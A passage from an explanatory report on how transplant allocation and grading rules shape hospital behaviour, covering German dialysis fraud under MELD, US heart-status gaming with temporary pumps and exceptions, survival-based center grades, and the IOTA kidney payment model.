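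European evidence is mixed. Most countries in Eurotransplant, the European organ-allocation network, adopted MELD in December 2006. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* (Quante, Benckert and colleagues, 2012) reports a significant fall in waiting-list deaths, but worse results after surgery in Germany, mainly among recipients scoring 30 or more. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that German waiting-list deaths nearly doubled relative to the number of active patients. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, liver transplants fell from 139 in 2005 to 68 in 2012, the average score at transplant rose from 15.8 to 20.1, and five-year survival fell from 79.9% to 60.3%. When a hospital has half as many livers to transplant, more of its patients will die waiting however well MELD ranks them, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the ranking was correct.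 The fall in survival is closer to what one would expect from giving livers to sicker people.

### False dialysis records in Germany

The dialysis rule gave German hospitals a simple way to cheat. If a hospital had reported that the patient in the example above was receiving dialysis, the creatinine value would have risen from 1 to 4. This would have added 13.3 points and raised the score from 15 to 28, without any change in the liver or any tampering with a blood sample.

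In the summer of 2012, the German press reported that the university hospital in Göttingen had sent Eurotransplant false data about its liver patients, including reports of dialysis that had not happened. Leipzig's university hospital had also wrongly reported 37 liver patients as having dialysis. A national audit commission reviewed all 24 of the country's liver transplant programs and in 2013 reported serious violations at four of them, including Göttingen and Leipzig.

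In 2015, a court acquitted the surgeon who had led the Göttingen program, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. The allocation rules had prohibited false reports, but parliament did not make them a crime until 2013, after the conduct at issue.

The scandal probably also harmed people other than the patients who lost their place to someone with a false score. Germany had 1,200 deceased donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013. Donation was already declining before the news broke, but the scandal likely caused some of the fall.

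Objective inputs did not prevent manipulation in these cases. The blood tests were harder to distort than a place in intensive care, but the dialysis entry was easier because it relied on the hospital's own report. It was also worth more points than most real changes in a patient's condition. But auditors could show that dialysis reports were false by comparing them with treatment records. It would have been much harder to show that a patient in intensive care hadn't needed to be there.

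### Points for what the formula misses

Some patients need a liver soon for reasons that MELD doesn't measure. A person with a small liver cancer may have nearly normal blood tests, but if the tumor grows or spreads, a transplant will no longer help. *Hepatocellular Carcinoma, Alpha Fetoprotein, and Liver Allocation for Transplantation* describes the evidence behind an exception for these patients. Early transplants for liver cancer had poor results, and only 20–40% of patients were alive after five years. An Italian study then limited the operation to people with one tumor under 5 cm or up to three tumors under 3 cm each, and 75% of them were alive after four years.

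US policy therefore replaced such patients' calculated MELD with a set number of points that rose the longer they waited. The first award proved far too generous. Patients with cancer went from under a tenth of US liver recipients before MELD to around a quarter within several years, and OPTN cut the starting award for the main group from 29 points in 2002 to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. Later it made these patients wait six months before receiving extra points and capped the points they could receive. *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases* (Brock, Washburn and Marvin, 2019) lists this "delay and cap" policy among the notable changes to the system.

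Most of this growth came from setting the award for small tumors too high, because nobody knew how many MELD points they should be worth. It wasn't gaming, since the patients had cancer and the policy explicitly covered them. But when the award is too high, patients without an exception need higher scores to get the same liver, which gives their doctors a reason to look for exceptions too.

### Six statuses for hearts

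US heart allocation has no equivalent of MELD. It ranks adults mainly by the treatment they are receiving, as liver allocation once did with intensive care. Until 2018 there were three tiers, and the top one, Status 1A, had become crowded. Parker, Churpek and colleagues found in *Trends in the Number and Medical Urgency of Adult Heart Transplant Candidates* that Status 1A patients died on the list at 6.2 times the rate of those in the lowest tier in 2006, but only 2.6 times in 2015. Centers had become more likely to list less urgent patients in Status 1A, using low doses of drugs or long-term heart pumps to qualify them. In *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*, which covers the reform that followed, Quader, Patel and colleagues (2025) also criticize the use of a status based on the treatment patients received rather than what they needed.

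In October 2018, OPTN replaced the three tiers with six. The table gives the typical patient in each tier and the number of adult transplants in 2024, from Colvin, Smith and colleagues' *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report: Heart*.

| Status | Typical adult candidate | Transplants in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On ECMO, a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs | 694 |
| 2 | In the hospital on a balloon pump or another temporary heart pump | 2,277 |
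| 3 | On high doses of heart-stimulating drugs, with close monitoring | 418 |
| 4 | Stable on a long-term implanted pump, or on lower doses of drugs | 490 |
| 5 | Needs another organ as well as a heart | 40 |
| 6 | Any other active candidate | 208 |

A balloon pump is a balloon on a catheter that doctors thread into the aorta, the body's main artery. The balloon inflates and deflates to help the heart push blood. Doctors use the pump for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep other organs working. According to Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for OPTN's board, the pump went into status 2 because patients on it had been dying on the waiting list at about the same rate as patients with the other status 2 devices.

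In 2016, before the board voted, commenters warned OPTN that a balloon pump is easier to insert than some devices that would bring a lower status, and that centers might use it to move patients up. The committee responded by tightening the entry requirements. Patients had to show signs of shock within one 24-hour period, including systolic blood pressure below 90 and low blood flow from the heart. In June 2018, a few months before the policy began, OPTN's ethics committee also warned that a doctor could raise a patient's rank by escalating treatment without medical need.

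### What hospitals did

Hospitals responded quickly and substantially. In *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers*, Parker, Chung and colleagues (2020) compared 1,567 patients listed in the first months of the new policy with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier. They used the earlier patients' treatments and measurements to work out which of the new statuses those patients would have had. The share of patients listed at Status 2 was 14 percentage points higher than predicted. The share listed with a balloon pump rose by 4 points, and the share on low-dose drugs fell by 18. Of these practices, exception requests rose the most, by 12 points, although the reform had aimed to reduce exceptions.

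Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, repeated the analysis with about 4,500 patients in each period. They expected 7.0% of candidates to be listed at status 1 or 2, but 25.5% were. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 91 of 96 centers listed significantly more high-priority patients than expected. The increase ranged from 4.8 to 50.4 percentage points. Centers in areas that had relied most on Status 1A before the reform were the most likely to use the new top statuses, which suggests that old habits or local competition carried over.

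Balloon pumps became far more common among people who received hearts, though estimates of the increase differ. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, cite Huckaby and colleagues' finding that the share of recipients kept alive on a balloon pump until a heart arrived rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Carmack gives a steeper rise, from 13% to nearly 40%. Carmack's higher figure is hard to reconcile with Colvin and colleagues' count of 952 recipients with balloon pumps in 2021, the peak year, which is about 28% of adult transplants.

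A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that doctors everywhere were using temporary pumps more for medical reasons. The best check is to look at hospitals that don't perform transplants. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* used two-month samples of cardiac intensive-care admissions from 14 North American centers, recorded in the year before the policy and the year after it, according to Physician's Weekly. Among patients in shock from heart failure, use of temporary devices rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centers but didn't change at hospitals without transplant programs, according to a summary of the paper. Fourteen centers is a small group, and transplant centers may adopt new devices sooner. But a general change in medical opinion should have reached the other hospitals to some extent, so the policy is the most likely cause of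 most of the increase.

Some of the harm fell on patients with long-term pumps, known as left ventricular assist devices (LVADs), who rank at status 4 while stable. Transplants in people supported only by an LVAD fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024. In *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device* (2025), OPTN accepted that the 2018 rules may have rewarded temporary devices too much, and proposed moving patients up to status 3 after six years on an LVAD and to status 2 after eight. Temporary pumps can also cause bleeding and interfere with blood flow to the abdominal organs.

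### Whether fewer people died

Adult heart candidates died on the waiting list at a rate of 14.9 per 100 patient-years in 2013, 8.7 in 2019 and 8.4 in 2024, according to Colvin and colleagues. (A hundred patient-years could be 100 people waiting a year each, or 200 waiting six months.) The reform does not appear to have caused the disaster that the gaming studies might lead a reader to expect, but it is also hard to credit it with much of the improvement. The policy began in October 2018, near the end of the period in which the rate fell, and the rate has barely changed since 2019. The annual number of adult heart transplants also nearly doubled between 2013 and 2024, helped by hearts from donors with hepatitis C and from donors whose hearts had stopped beating.

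The reform looks better in studies of the most urgent patients. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that among high-urgency patients not on ECMO, fewer died or deteriorated on the list after the policy change, and three-year survival after transplant stayed about the same. Comparisons within the top statuses can overstate the benefit, because the death rate there will fall if centers put healthier patients into those statuses, even if no lives are saved. But the patients in this study showed more signs of severe illness after the change, which is some evidence against that explanation.

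Patients on ECMO are better evidence, because few doctors would connect someone to a heart-lung machine just to gain priority. Quader and colleagues cite a study in which these patients' waiting-list mortality fell from 19.3% to 6.3% and their wait on the machine fell from seven days to four. The reform appears to have helped these patients, who are among those OPTN most wanted to help, by getting them hearts sooner. It also drew many less urgent patients into the status just below theirs.

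### A threshold, a benefit and a cost

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. A designer publishes a rule that classifies people by their recorded features. The people then decide whether a better classification is worth the burden of changing those features. Anagnostides and colleagues apply the idea to heart allocation, treating the temporary pump as the feature a hospital can change.

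Suppose patients' true urgency is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a rule gives priority to anyone whose measured urgency is at least 60. Suppose also that priority is worth 20 units to the patient and hospital, and that each point added to the measured figure carries a burden of 1 unit in money, effort and medical risk. A patient at 50 needs 10 more points, a burden of 10 for a benefit of 20, so the hospital raises the figure. A patient at 35 would need 25 points, which isn't worth it. The break-even point is 40, so a rule meant to select the most urgent 40% of patients selects 60% of all patients.

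A designer who anticipates this can raise the threshold to 80. Only patients whose true urgency is at least 60 will then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the rule selects exactly the patients it was meant to. But to be recognized as urgent, everyone between 60 and 80 has to undergo some treatment they don't need. For a patient at exactly 60, the burden of that treatment cancels out the whole benefit of being recognized.

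The correction also fails if hospitals differ. Suppose a more cautious hospital counts each added point as a 2-unit drawback, perhaps because its doctors dislike inserting a pump without a clear need. It will add at most 10 points. With the threshold at 80, its patient at 65 stays below the threshold while another hospital's patient at 61 rises above it. No single threshold can fix this, and the range of 4.8 to 50.4 points that Ran and colleagues found suggests that heart centers differ greatly in how readily they respond.

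The advantage of status 2 also shrinks as more patients are listed at it. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of candidates at status 2 rose from 20.2% to 31.0%, and their transplant rate fell by 14.3%. This gives centers a reason to seek status 1 for their patients instead. The share of candidates at status 1 rose from 4.2% to 9.3% over the same years.

### Requiring proof that drugs had failed

By October 2022, OPTN's data showed that patients who had qualified for status 2 with a balloon pump were dying at a rate closer to that of status 3 patients. OPTN's heart committee first considered moving the pump down to status 3. A subcommittee rejected the idea because some patients in shock really are in danger, and the pump is the best treatment for them.

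Under the rule that the OPTN board approved in December 2023, a center seeking Status 2 for an adult on a mechanical heart pump has to show that it first gave inotropes, drugs that make the heart beat harder, and that they didn't stabilize the patient. *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (OPTN, 2023), the official notice, requires either one drug at a high dose (for dobutamine, at least 7.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute) or two drugs at lower doses. While on the drugs, the patient must still show all the signs of shock within one 24-hour period. Status 2 lasts 14 days, and to renew it the center must show that it tried to take the patient off the pump and failed.

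Carmack's briefing applied the rule to 2,206 past registrations at status 2 with a balloon pump, from 2018 to 2021. Only 16.8% came from patients who had earlier qualified for status 3 on inotropes. In the clinical data that centers report for each patient, 34.7% had the required drugs and measurements. The briefing concludes that between 65% and 83% would not have qualified. That range may overstate how many patients didn't need a pump, because centers had no reason to try the drugs first, or to record that they had, when the rules didn't require it.

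Some clinicians objected that the rule interferes with medical judgment. Because inotropes can set off dangerous heart rhythms, the committee added a route into status 2 for patients who have this reaction. It also kept an emergency route for patients too unstable for the usual measurements, such as those who have needed CPR. Of the 251 OPTN members who gave an opinion, 53% supported the proposal and 12% opposed it.

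The rule also covers small pumps that doctors pass through a blood vessel into the heart, the best known of which is the Impella. The subcommittee feared that centers would otherwise switch from balloon pumps to these devices, and the switch was already under way. In 2024, 974 adults received a heart while supported by an Impella alone, compared with 716 on a balloon pump alone, so a rule restricted to balloon pumps would have missed the larger group. Part of the recorded growth in Impella use comes from a change in how OPTN classifies one model, and many doctors prefer the newer device for medical reasons.

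The rule took almost two years to take effect because the new reporting forms needed federal approval. It began on September 17, 2025, according to heart committee minutes (OPTN, 2025). The committee expected exception requests to rise at first. Members also pointed out that a patient on a temporary pump who doesn't meet the new definition of shock has no standard route into status 3, so the center may have to request an exception even for that lower rank.

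The national figures for 2024 end before the rule took effect, so they can't show whether it moved hearts to sicker patients. An earlier change gives a little reason to expect an effect. In October 2022, OPTN amended the requirements for extending a patient's time in a high status. After two years of monitoring, members of OPTN's policy oversight committee appeared to agree that the change had met its objectives, according to the same minutes. The risk is that hospitals will respond to the new rule by applying through the exception process, which has a lower standard of proof.

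### Exceptions that arrive after the heart

When a center requests an exception for a heart patient, the patient gets the higher status at once, and a regional board of transplant professionals reviews the request afterward. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) examined every such request for adults listed between October 2018 and May 2025. Of the 30,369 people listed, 11,508 (38%) had at least one request. The boards approved 96.9% of all requests. The share of patients with requests ranged from 0% to 100% across centers, with a median of 25.9%.

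The median request took three days to reach the board. By the time their requests reached it, 3,007 patients (26.1%) had already received a heart. The board later denied the requests of 174 of them. Half of the denied patients who received a heart at status 2 would otherwise have been at status 4, and more than a quarter at status 6.

Ahn and colleagues traced 163 of the hearts given to patients whose requests boards later denied and found 11,374 other candidates who could have received offers first. Within six weeks, 163 of those candidates (the matching number is a coincidence) had died or become too sick for a transplant. The denied requests didn't cause all of these outcomes, since each heart could have gone to only one person and many candidates would have turned it down or kept waiting regardless. The average harm to each skipped patient was small, but the boards reviewed the requests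 too late to prevent it.

Exceptions have become a main route to the highest urgency tiers for some groups of patients. In *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*, they account for about three-quarters of the status 1 and status 2 transplants in patients with LVADs. In the sample used by *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, 1,115 of 1,802 status 2 candidates (62%) had an exception. A tier's written criteria no longer describe its patients when most of them enter by exception.

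### Correcting a crude score

Many heart doctors would disagree that all this is gaming, because six statuses can't capture every way a heart fails. Some patients have hearts too stiff or unusually shaped for the standard pumps, so they can't qualify through a device however sick they become. Others have dangerous heart rhythms that don't show up in blood pressure readings. A doctor who requests an exception for such a patient may be making the ranking more accurate. Without the request, the patient could die because the rules don't account for their condition.

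If exceptions correct the score, patients who have them should be about as likely to die without a transplant as others in the same status. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* tested this for patients listed between November 2018 and December 2022. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions died at a higher rate than those who met the standard criteria, which supports the doctors. In statuses 1 and 2, they died at a lower rate, but their rate was still much closer to the rate for others in their status than to the rate for patients in lower statuses. Moving them all down would therefore have ranked them less accurately. The study concludes that patients with exceptions were in roughly the right status.

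Several clinicians also told OPTN that patients on balloon pumps die less often because the pump works, so a low death rate doesn't show that they didn't need it. This is a serious objection to judging need by deaths on the list, since any effective treatment will make its patients look less urgent. But it doesn't fit the timing well. The pump also worked before 2018, when its patients died at about the same rate as others with status 2 devices. Afterward, their death rate was closer to that of status 3 patients. The device hadn't changed, so it is more likely that centers were using it for less sick patients. Faster transplants may also have contributed. In a study by Hanff and colleagues that Carmack cites, 82% of status 2 candidates received a heart within 28 days, which left little time for them to deteriorate.

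Better evidence would come from measuring how sick patients were before the treatment or request that raised their status. Ahn and colleagues used a score, based mostly on blood tests, that runs from 1 to 50 and predicts deaths on the waiting list more accurately than the six statuses do. At first listing, the median was 39 for patients whose requests the boards approved and 36 for those with a denial, so the boards distinguished sicker patients from healthier ones to some degree, even though they approved almost everything. Comparing this score between patients with exceptions and patients ranked just below them would be more informative. If the two groups had similar scores before the request, the exception gave priority without greater need.

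Removing a reward also helps test why doctors used a treatment, as it did for intensive care in 2002. Since September 2025, a balloon pump alone has no longer qualified a patient for status 2. If centers now use fewer pumps and deaths among patients in shock don't rise, much of the earlier use was for priority. If deaths rise, or if doctors keep using pumps at the same rate, the clinicians were right that much of that use was medically necessary. Researchers would have to follow patients on every kind of temporary pump, and those with exceptions, because centers can stop using balloon pumps and still get patients the higher status through another device or an exception.

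## Grading transplant hospitals on survival

After a transplant center obtains an organ for a patient, it must still decide whether to operate, and its grade depends partly on how the patient does afterward. Regulators use survival grades to expose poor care. Many people in the field fear that the grades also penalize centers for accepting risky kidneys and frail patients, leading cautious centers to refuse both, but the evidence supports only part of that fear.

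### How many failures a center should have had

SRTR publishes a report on every center each January and July. The one-year survival figures cover transplants from a two-and-a-half-year period, and a patient's death counts as a failed graft even if the organ was working.

SRTR estimates how many failures a center should have had by fitting a Cox regression, the method behind KDRI, to transplants of that organ across the country. The model estimates each recipient's probability of failure from recorded facts about the recipient, the donor and the operation. The expected number of failures is the sum of these probabilities, so a center with 100 recipients whose average risk is 5% has five expected failures.

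SRTR then estimates the center's hazard ratio, meaning its failure rate relative to the national rate for similar transplants:

Hazard ratio = (observed failures + 2) ÷ (expected failures + 2)

The added twos represent a starting assumption that the center is about average, which matters less as data accumulate. If the center in the example has five failures, its ratio is 7 ÷ 7, or 1. If it has ten, twice as many as expected, its ratio is 12 ÷ 7, or 1.71, rather than 2.

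An OPTN committee reviews a center if there is more than a 50% probability that its true ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold for adult transplants rose from 1.75 to 2.25 in March 2025, according to SRTR's *For Transplant Center Professionals*. *Effects of High-Risk Kidneys on Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients Program Quality* (Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues, 2016) describes two older rules. Until late 2014, a center qualified for review if it had more than 1.5 times the expected failures, more than three failures above the expected number, and a result unlikely to be due to chance. After that, it qualified if there was a 75% probability that its ratio was above 1.2, or a 10% probability that it was above 2.5.

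The table applies all four rules to the center with five expected failures. The percentages are based on SRTR's assumption that failures follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Rule for adult transplants | Failures that trigger a flag | Chance of a flag if care is average | Chance of a flag if the failure rate is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2014 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
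| From December 2014 | 9 | 6.8% | 67% |
| Threshold of 1.75 | 11 | 1.4% | 42% |
| Threshold of 2.25, since March 2025 | 15 | 0.02% | 8% |

The current rule would almost never flag an average center of this size, but it would also miss a center with double the normal failure rate more than nine times in ten. The real calculation differs slightly from the table's. Malamon, Ho and colleagues (2023) explain in *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance* that the committee replaced the single one-year measure with two in July 2022. One covers the first 90 days, and the other covers the rest of the first year for grafts that survive that long. The five expected failures would be split between the two tests, leaving each with less data.

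### Hard cases and bad luck

Suppose the same center, with five failures observed and five expected, accepts one more patient, who has a 20% risk of failure. The expected number rises to 5.2 whether or not the graft fails. If the graft works, the center's ratio falls to 7 ÷ 7.2, or 0.97. If it fails, the ratio rises to 8 ÷ 7.2, or 1.11. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average exactly 1. If the model's risk estimate is correct, accepting a high-risk patient carries no penalty on average.

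But a single failure raises the ratio four times as much as a single success lowers it. At a center with 50 failures observed and 50 expected, the same failure would raise the ratio only to about 1.02. A small center's grade therefore depends more on luck than a large center's, and a director who fears an investigation may turn the patient away even if the risk adjustment is perfect. A small center can also have a clean record by luck. An average center with one expected failure has a 37% chance of having none, and SRTR explains that a center with that record may still miss the top tier of its five-tier public rating.

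The adjustment also accounts only for what centers report. If a surgeon can see that a patient is frail but the form has no field for it, the expected number will be too low and the difference will count against the center. SRTR treats a blank field as the lowest-risk answer, so centers can't gain by leaving out data and have a reason to record every illness a patient has. This makes the prediction more accurate as long as the illnesses are real.

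Snyder and colleagues, several of whom worked at SRTR, used the June 2015 reports on 229 adult kidney programs to test whether the adjustment works for risky kidneys. Before adjustment, kidneys with a higher KDPI failed more often. After adjustment, the pattern disappeared, and programs that used many kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more had no worse ratios than programs that used few.

The committee's rules flagged 30 of the programs for graft survival, patient survival or both. All 30 also had worse results than expected with their lower-risk kidneys. Snyder and colleagues calculated that a program with expected results for lower-risk kidneys, but twice the expected failures among high-risk ones, would have had only an 11% chance of being flagged. No program in the data reached twice the expected failures among high-risk kidneys.

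They also simulated the effect of transplanting the kidneys that went unused, assuming each would have had the same outcome as a transplanted kidney with a similar KDPI and donor age. The programs' ratios barely changed, with a correlation above 0.98 between the old and new figures. This simulation is the weakest part of the study, because surgeons may have refused the unused kidneys for defects that KDPI and age don't capture. But the results for kidneys that centers did transplant are good evidence that a high KDPI alone was not lowering any program's grade.

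### What a flag can cost

The OPTN committee sends a flagged center an inquiry and begins monitoring its performance. Until 2019, CMS could also withdraw a center's Medicare funding, under 2007 rules that tied the funding to risk-adjusted survival. Schold (2014) judged in *Regulation and Accountable Care in Kidney Transplantation* that a center would be unlikely to keep its transplant program without this funding. Medicare covers most adults who receive a deceased donor's kidney, so few kidney programs could operate without its funding.

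Private insurers may also use SRTR's reports to decide which centers to contract with, and patients can use them to choose a hospital. This pressure can help patients. Allyson Hart, who helped design SRTR's tools for patients, told the Associated Press that asking a center why others transplant people faster can be enough to make it accept organ offers more aggressively.

### Transplant volume after a poor grade

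Transplant volume fell at kidney centers with poor grades. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*, followed 203 adult kidney centers through six consecutive reports, from January 2007 to July 2009. Of these, 46 (23%) had at least one report in which one-year graft or patient survival was significantly worse than expected. Volume at those centers fell by an average of 22.4 transplants, while volume at the other centers rose by an average of 7.8.

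Part of the change looks like caution. The low-rated centers made less use of kidneys that had spent a long time on ice, and centers without a poor grade were more likely to increase the share of their transplants that used older or less healthy donors. This is what one would expect if the low-rated centers believed that risky kidneys had caused their poor grades.

But the low-rated centers also did fewer transplants of kidneys from living donors, which generally last longest. A center that was only avoiding risk would have tried to keep doing those. The low-rated centers also treated fewer privately insured patients, which suggests that insurers or patients were going elsewhere. And some of these centers probably had real problems with their care. If a center with too many deaths does fewer transplants while it fixes the cause, the grade may have worked as intended, provided that the center's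 patients can get transplants elsewhere.

Schold and colleagues compared centers that differed in other ways, so their study can't show how much of the gap the grade caused. Snyder and colleagues describe an informal survey at a 2009 transplant management meeting, in which respondents from low-performing centers were more likely to report selecting patients and donors more strictly because they feared a poor grade. The survey is weak evidence, but its result is consistent with the change in the kidneys that low-rated centers used.

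Centers may refuse risky kidneys for fear that they will lower the center's grade, even if that fear is mistaken. A center that refuses a high-KDPI kidney gives up a transplant and, on average, gains nothing in its grade. Some centers seem to have done this, which is almost the reverse of gaming because it gives up part of the goal without improving the measure.

Heart centers provide some evidence that hospitals don't simply become more cautious as their grades depend more on chance. Anagnostides and colleagues found that small heart centers, whose grades depend most on chance, accepted offers at a rate nearly 50% higher than large ones. Small centers also receive far fewer offers and lose more patients on the waiting list, so they may be unable to turn down as many offers, whatever they think of the grades.

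### Patients removed from the list

A center can also protect its survival grade by not transplanting its sickest patients. Anagnostides and colleagues found that about 20% of US adult heart candidates from 2010 to 2024 left the waiting list for reasons other than a transplant or death. Centers recorded more than a third of these patients as too sick for a transplant and nearly another third as "Other", so outsiders can't tell from that category what happened to them.

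SRTR's measure of deaths before transplant includes deaths that occur after a center removes a patient from the waiting list. SRTR keeps following patients after removal and uses Medicare and other federal death records to find out who died. If a center removes a patient as too sick and the patient dies a month later, the death still counts against the center. However, SRTR stops following patients who transfer to another center, and it stops following those removed because they recovered 60 days after their removal. Anagnostides and colleagues argue that centers have a reason to remove patients who are deteriorating because the death will then not count, which is wrong for this measure.

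A center doesn't need to remove a dying patient from the list to keep that patient out of its post-transplant results, because it can decline every offer instead. The 20% figure also covers every heart center, whatever its grade. Many of the removals must have been medically sound, because some patients become too sick to survive the operation. Comparing removals at the same centers before and after a flag would be a much better test of whether grades cause removals.

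All of these figures leave out patients whom a center never lists. A committee at each center decides whom to list, partly on subjective grounds, and regulators see almost nothing of those decisions. If grades lead centers to avoid frail patients, the easiest way to do so is not to list them.

### Waiting until May

Grades could also affect when centers take risks. Anagnostides and colleagues looked for signs in national heart data from 2010 to 2024 that centers become cautious as a reporting deadline approaches. They describe reporting windows that close in April and October. In May, just after the spring deadline, the number of transplants and the share of offers that centers accepted both rose by a statistically significant amount.

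The rise was small in absolute terms, and centers accepted under 1% of offers in every month. Anagnostides and colleagues say the timing fits centers delaying riskier operations until a new cycle begins. They add that only a more rigorous causal analysis could rule out unobserved medical or logistical explanations.

SRTR's calendar gives another reason for doubt, because putting off an operation from late April to early May would gain a center almost nothing. In April, centers check and correct their data for the next report. The survival figures cover transplants up to June 30 or December 31, so April and May transplants enter the same report. Each report covers two and a half years and a new one appears every six months, so a failed graft stays in about five reports in a row.

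Centers might still misunderstand the calendar, or staff might be busy with data checks in April. But the theory also predicts a jump in November, and the paper reports one only for May. It would be better to test July and January, when a delay would move a transplant into a later report.

### Dropping the Medicare threshold

In September 2019, CMS stopped requiring transplant centers to meet a survival threshold to renew their Medicare certification. CMS had come to believe that the threshold discouraged centers from transplanting higher-risk patients and using lower-quality organs. New programs must still meet a survival standard to be certified.

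Non-use of kidneys rose in the five years after the repeal, when it should have fallen if fear of losing Medicare funding had been the main reason for refusing them. The rise doesn't show that the threshold was harmless, because other causes, such as wider sharing, were pushing non-use up at the same time. Some of the incentive also remained after 2019, because OPTN kept flagging centers for poor survival and insurers could still read the reports.

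### Four measures instead of one

OPTN has since added two measures that count against a center for being too cautious. The current criteria for adult transplants each require a probability above 50%.

| Measure | Ratio that brings a flag | First used to flag centers |
|---|---|---|
| Graft failure in the first 90 days | Above 2.25 | Approved in 2022, at a lower threshold |
| Graft failure in the rest of the first year | Above 2.25 | Approved in 2022, at a lower threshold |
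| Acceptance of organ offers | Below 0.30 | Summer 2023 |
| Deaths before transplant | Above 1.75 | Summer 2024 |

The acceptance ratio compares the number of organs a center accepted and transplanted with the number an average center would have accepted from the same offers. It gives a cautious center a reason to accept more offers, but the standard is easy to meet. A center expected to accept 20 organs in a year is flagged only if it accepts about four or fewer.

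The ratio also leaves out the refusals that matter most for non-use, because SRTR counts only offers of organs that some center eventually transplanted. If ten centers refuse a kidney and nobody ever takes it, none of those refusals counts against them. The rule has a practical reason, since some organs are unusable and a center shouldn't lose points for recognizing one. But the measure mainly penalizes a center for refusing organs that others accept. If all centers became more cautious together, the expected number of acceptances would fall too, and their grades might not change.

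Once an OPO starts skipping down the list to place an organ out of sequence, SRTR ignores further refusals but still counts an acceptance. A center can therefore raise its ratio by taking such organs, and declining them doesn't lower it.

Counting deaths before transplant should push centers to find organs for their sickest patients sooner. A center that refuses too many kidneys can no longer rely on good survival among the few patients it transplants, because deaths among those still waiting now count. But the measure also gives centers a new reason not to list the sickest patients, since the grades still omit anyone a center refused to list.

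SRTR also publishes the death rate after listing, which would be harder to distort. It covers everyone a center lists, whether or not they receive a transplant, with up to seven years of follow-up for kidneys. Choosing only the healthiest candidates for surgery would do little to improve this rate if the others died waiting. However, OPTN doesn't use it to flag centers, and it still depends on whom the center agrees to list.

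### Paying for more transplants

The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model is a larger change because it pays hospitals for doing more kidney transplants. This mandatory Medicare program runs from July 2025 to June 2031. According to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model*, the agency selected about half of the country's donation service areas, the regions that OPOs serve, and enrolled all eligible kidney transplant hospitals in them. AHCJ's *Medicare is experimenting with how it pays for kidney transplants* reports that the selection was random and included 103 hospitals.

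Each hospital can earn up to 100 points a year. Sixty depend on how many kidney transplants it performs relative to a target set for that hospital, 20 on its acceptance of organ offers, and 20 on graft survival. For acceptance, CMS compares a hospital either with others nationally or with its own past record, so a hospital that starts out accepting very few offers can still earn points by improving.

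A hospital can receive up to $15,000 or owe up to $2,000 for each qualifying Medicare transplant, according to *Nephrologists Weigh Wins, Losses From 5 Years of Value-Based Kidney Care* (McNulty, 2026). With 100 such transplants, it could gain at most $1.5 million or lose at most $200,000.

IOTA awards three times as many points for volume as for survival, which creates the opposite incentive to the old Medicare rule. A hospital might gain points overall by transplanting a poor kidney into a patient who would have done better to wait. A kidney that lasts two years also earns as many volume points as one that lasts fifteen. OPTN's survival flags limit this incentive, but less strictly since the threshold rose to 2.25.

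The survival part of the score covers a longer period after transplant than OPTN's measures. It is the number of working grafts divided by the number of transplants the hospital has performed since the model began, according to CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A kidney transplanted in 2025 that fails in 2029 would still lower the 2029 score, but it would not affect OPTN's flags.

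In the first year, that calculation did not account for difficult cases, so a hospital that transplanted frail patients would have scored worse than one that gave equally good care to healthier patients. CMS's *Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 1, 2026, revised the model for its second year. McNulty reports that the quality score now includes risk adjustment.

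At least one hospital, UC San Diego Health, has responded as CMS hoped. In UNOS's *IOTA Dashboard brings kidney transplant performance data into focus*, a staff member named Liggett said the hospital needs to use as many organs as it can "to keep our achievement volume up". The hospital has also reviewed its post-transplant care to help patients survive longer. Using more organs could become gaming if the extra organs do patients little good, but reviewing care is plainly an honest response. The article promotes UNOS's own software, so the hospital may not be typical.

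Early national results are encouraging. In the model's first nine months, transplant volume rose by 5% at 97 participating centers and fell by 3% at 80 others, according to an analysis presented in October 2026 by Syed Ali Husain of NYU Langone, a coauthor who works at a participating center. Because CMS chose the regions at random, the model probably caused much of the eight-point gap. Hospitals changed their behavior before any had received a bonus or paid a penalty.

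However, the gap may exaggerate how many more people got kidneys. Centers inside and outside the model compete for the same deceased donors' kidneys, so a participant that accepts more offers may be taking kidneys that a nonparticipant would have used. If the two groups' centers were the same size on average, the combined increase would be only about 1.4%. The national number of transplants and the rate of non-use will be better measures of the benefit than the difference between the groups. Nine months is also too short to learn whether the additional grafts will last.

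Husain thinks the penalty is too small to change the behavior of centers that believe they can't improve. That is plausible, since the maximum is $2,000 per transplant, but a larger penalty would also make it more tempting to transplant a kidney just to raise the count. AIR's *The Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Evaluation* (2026) announces a formal evaluation. To detect such gaming, the evaluation would need to track how long the additional kidneys last and compare their recipients with similar patients who kept waiting.

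## Grading procurement organizations on organ counts

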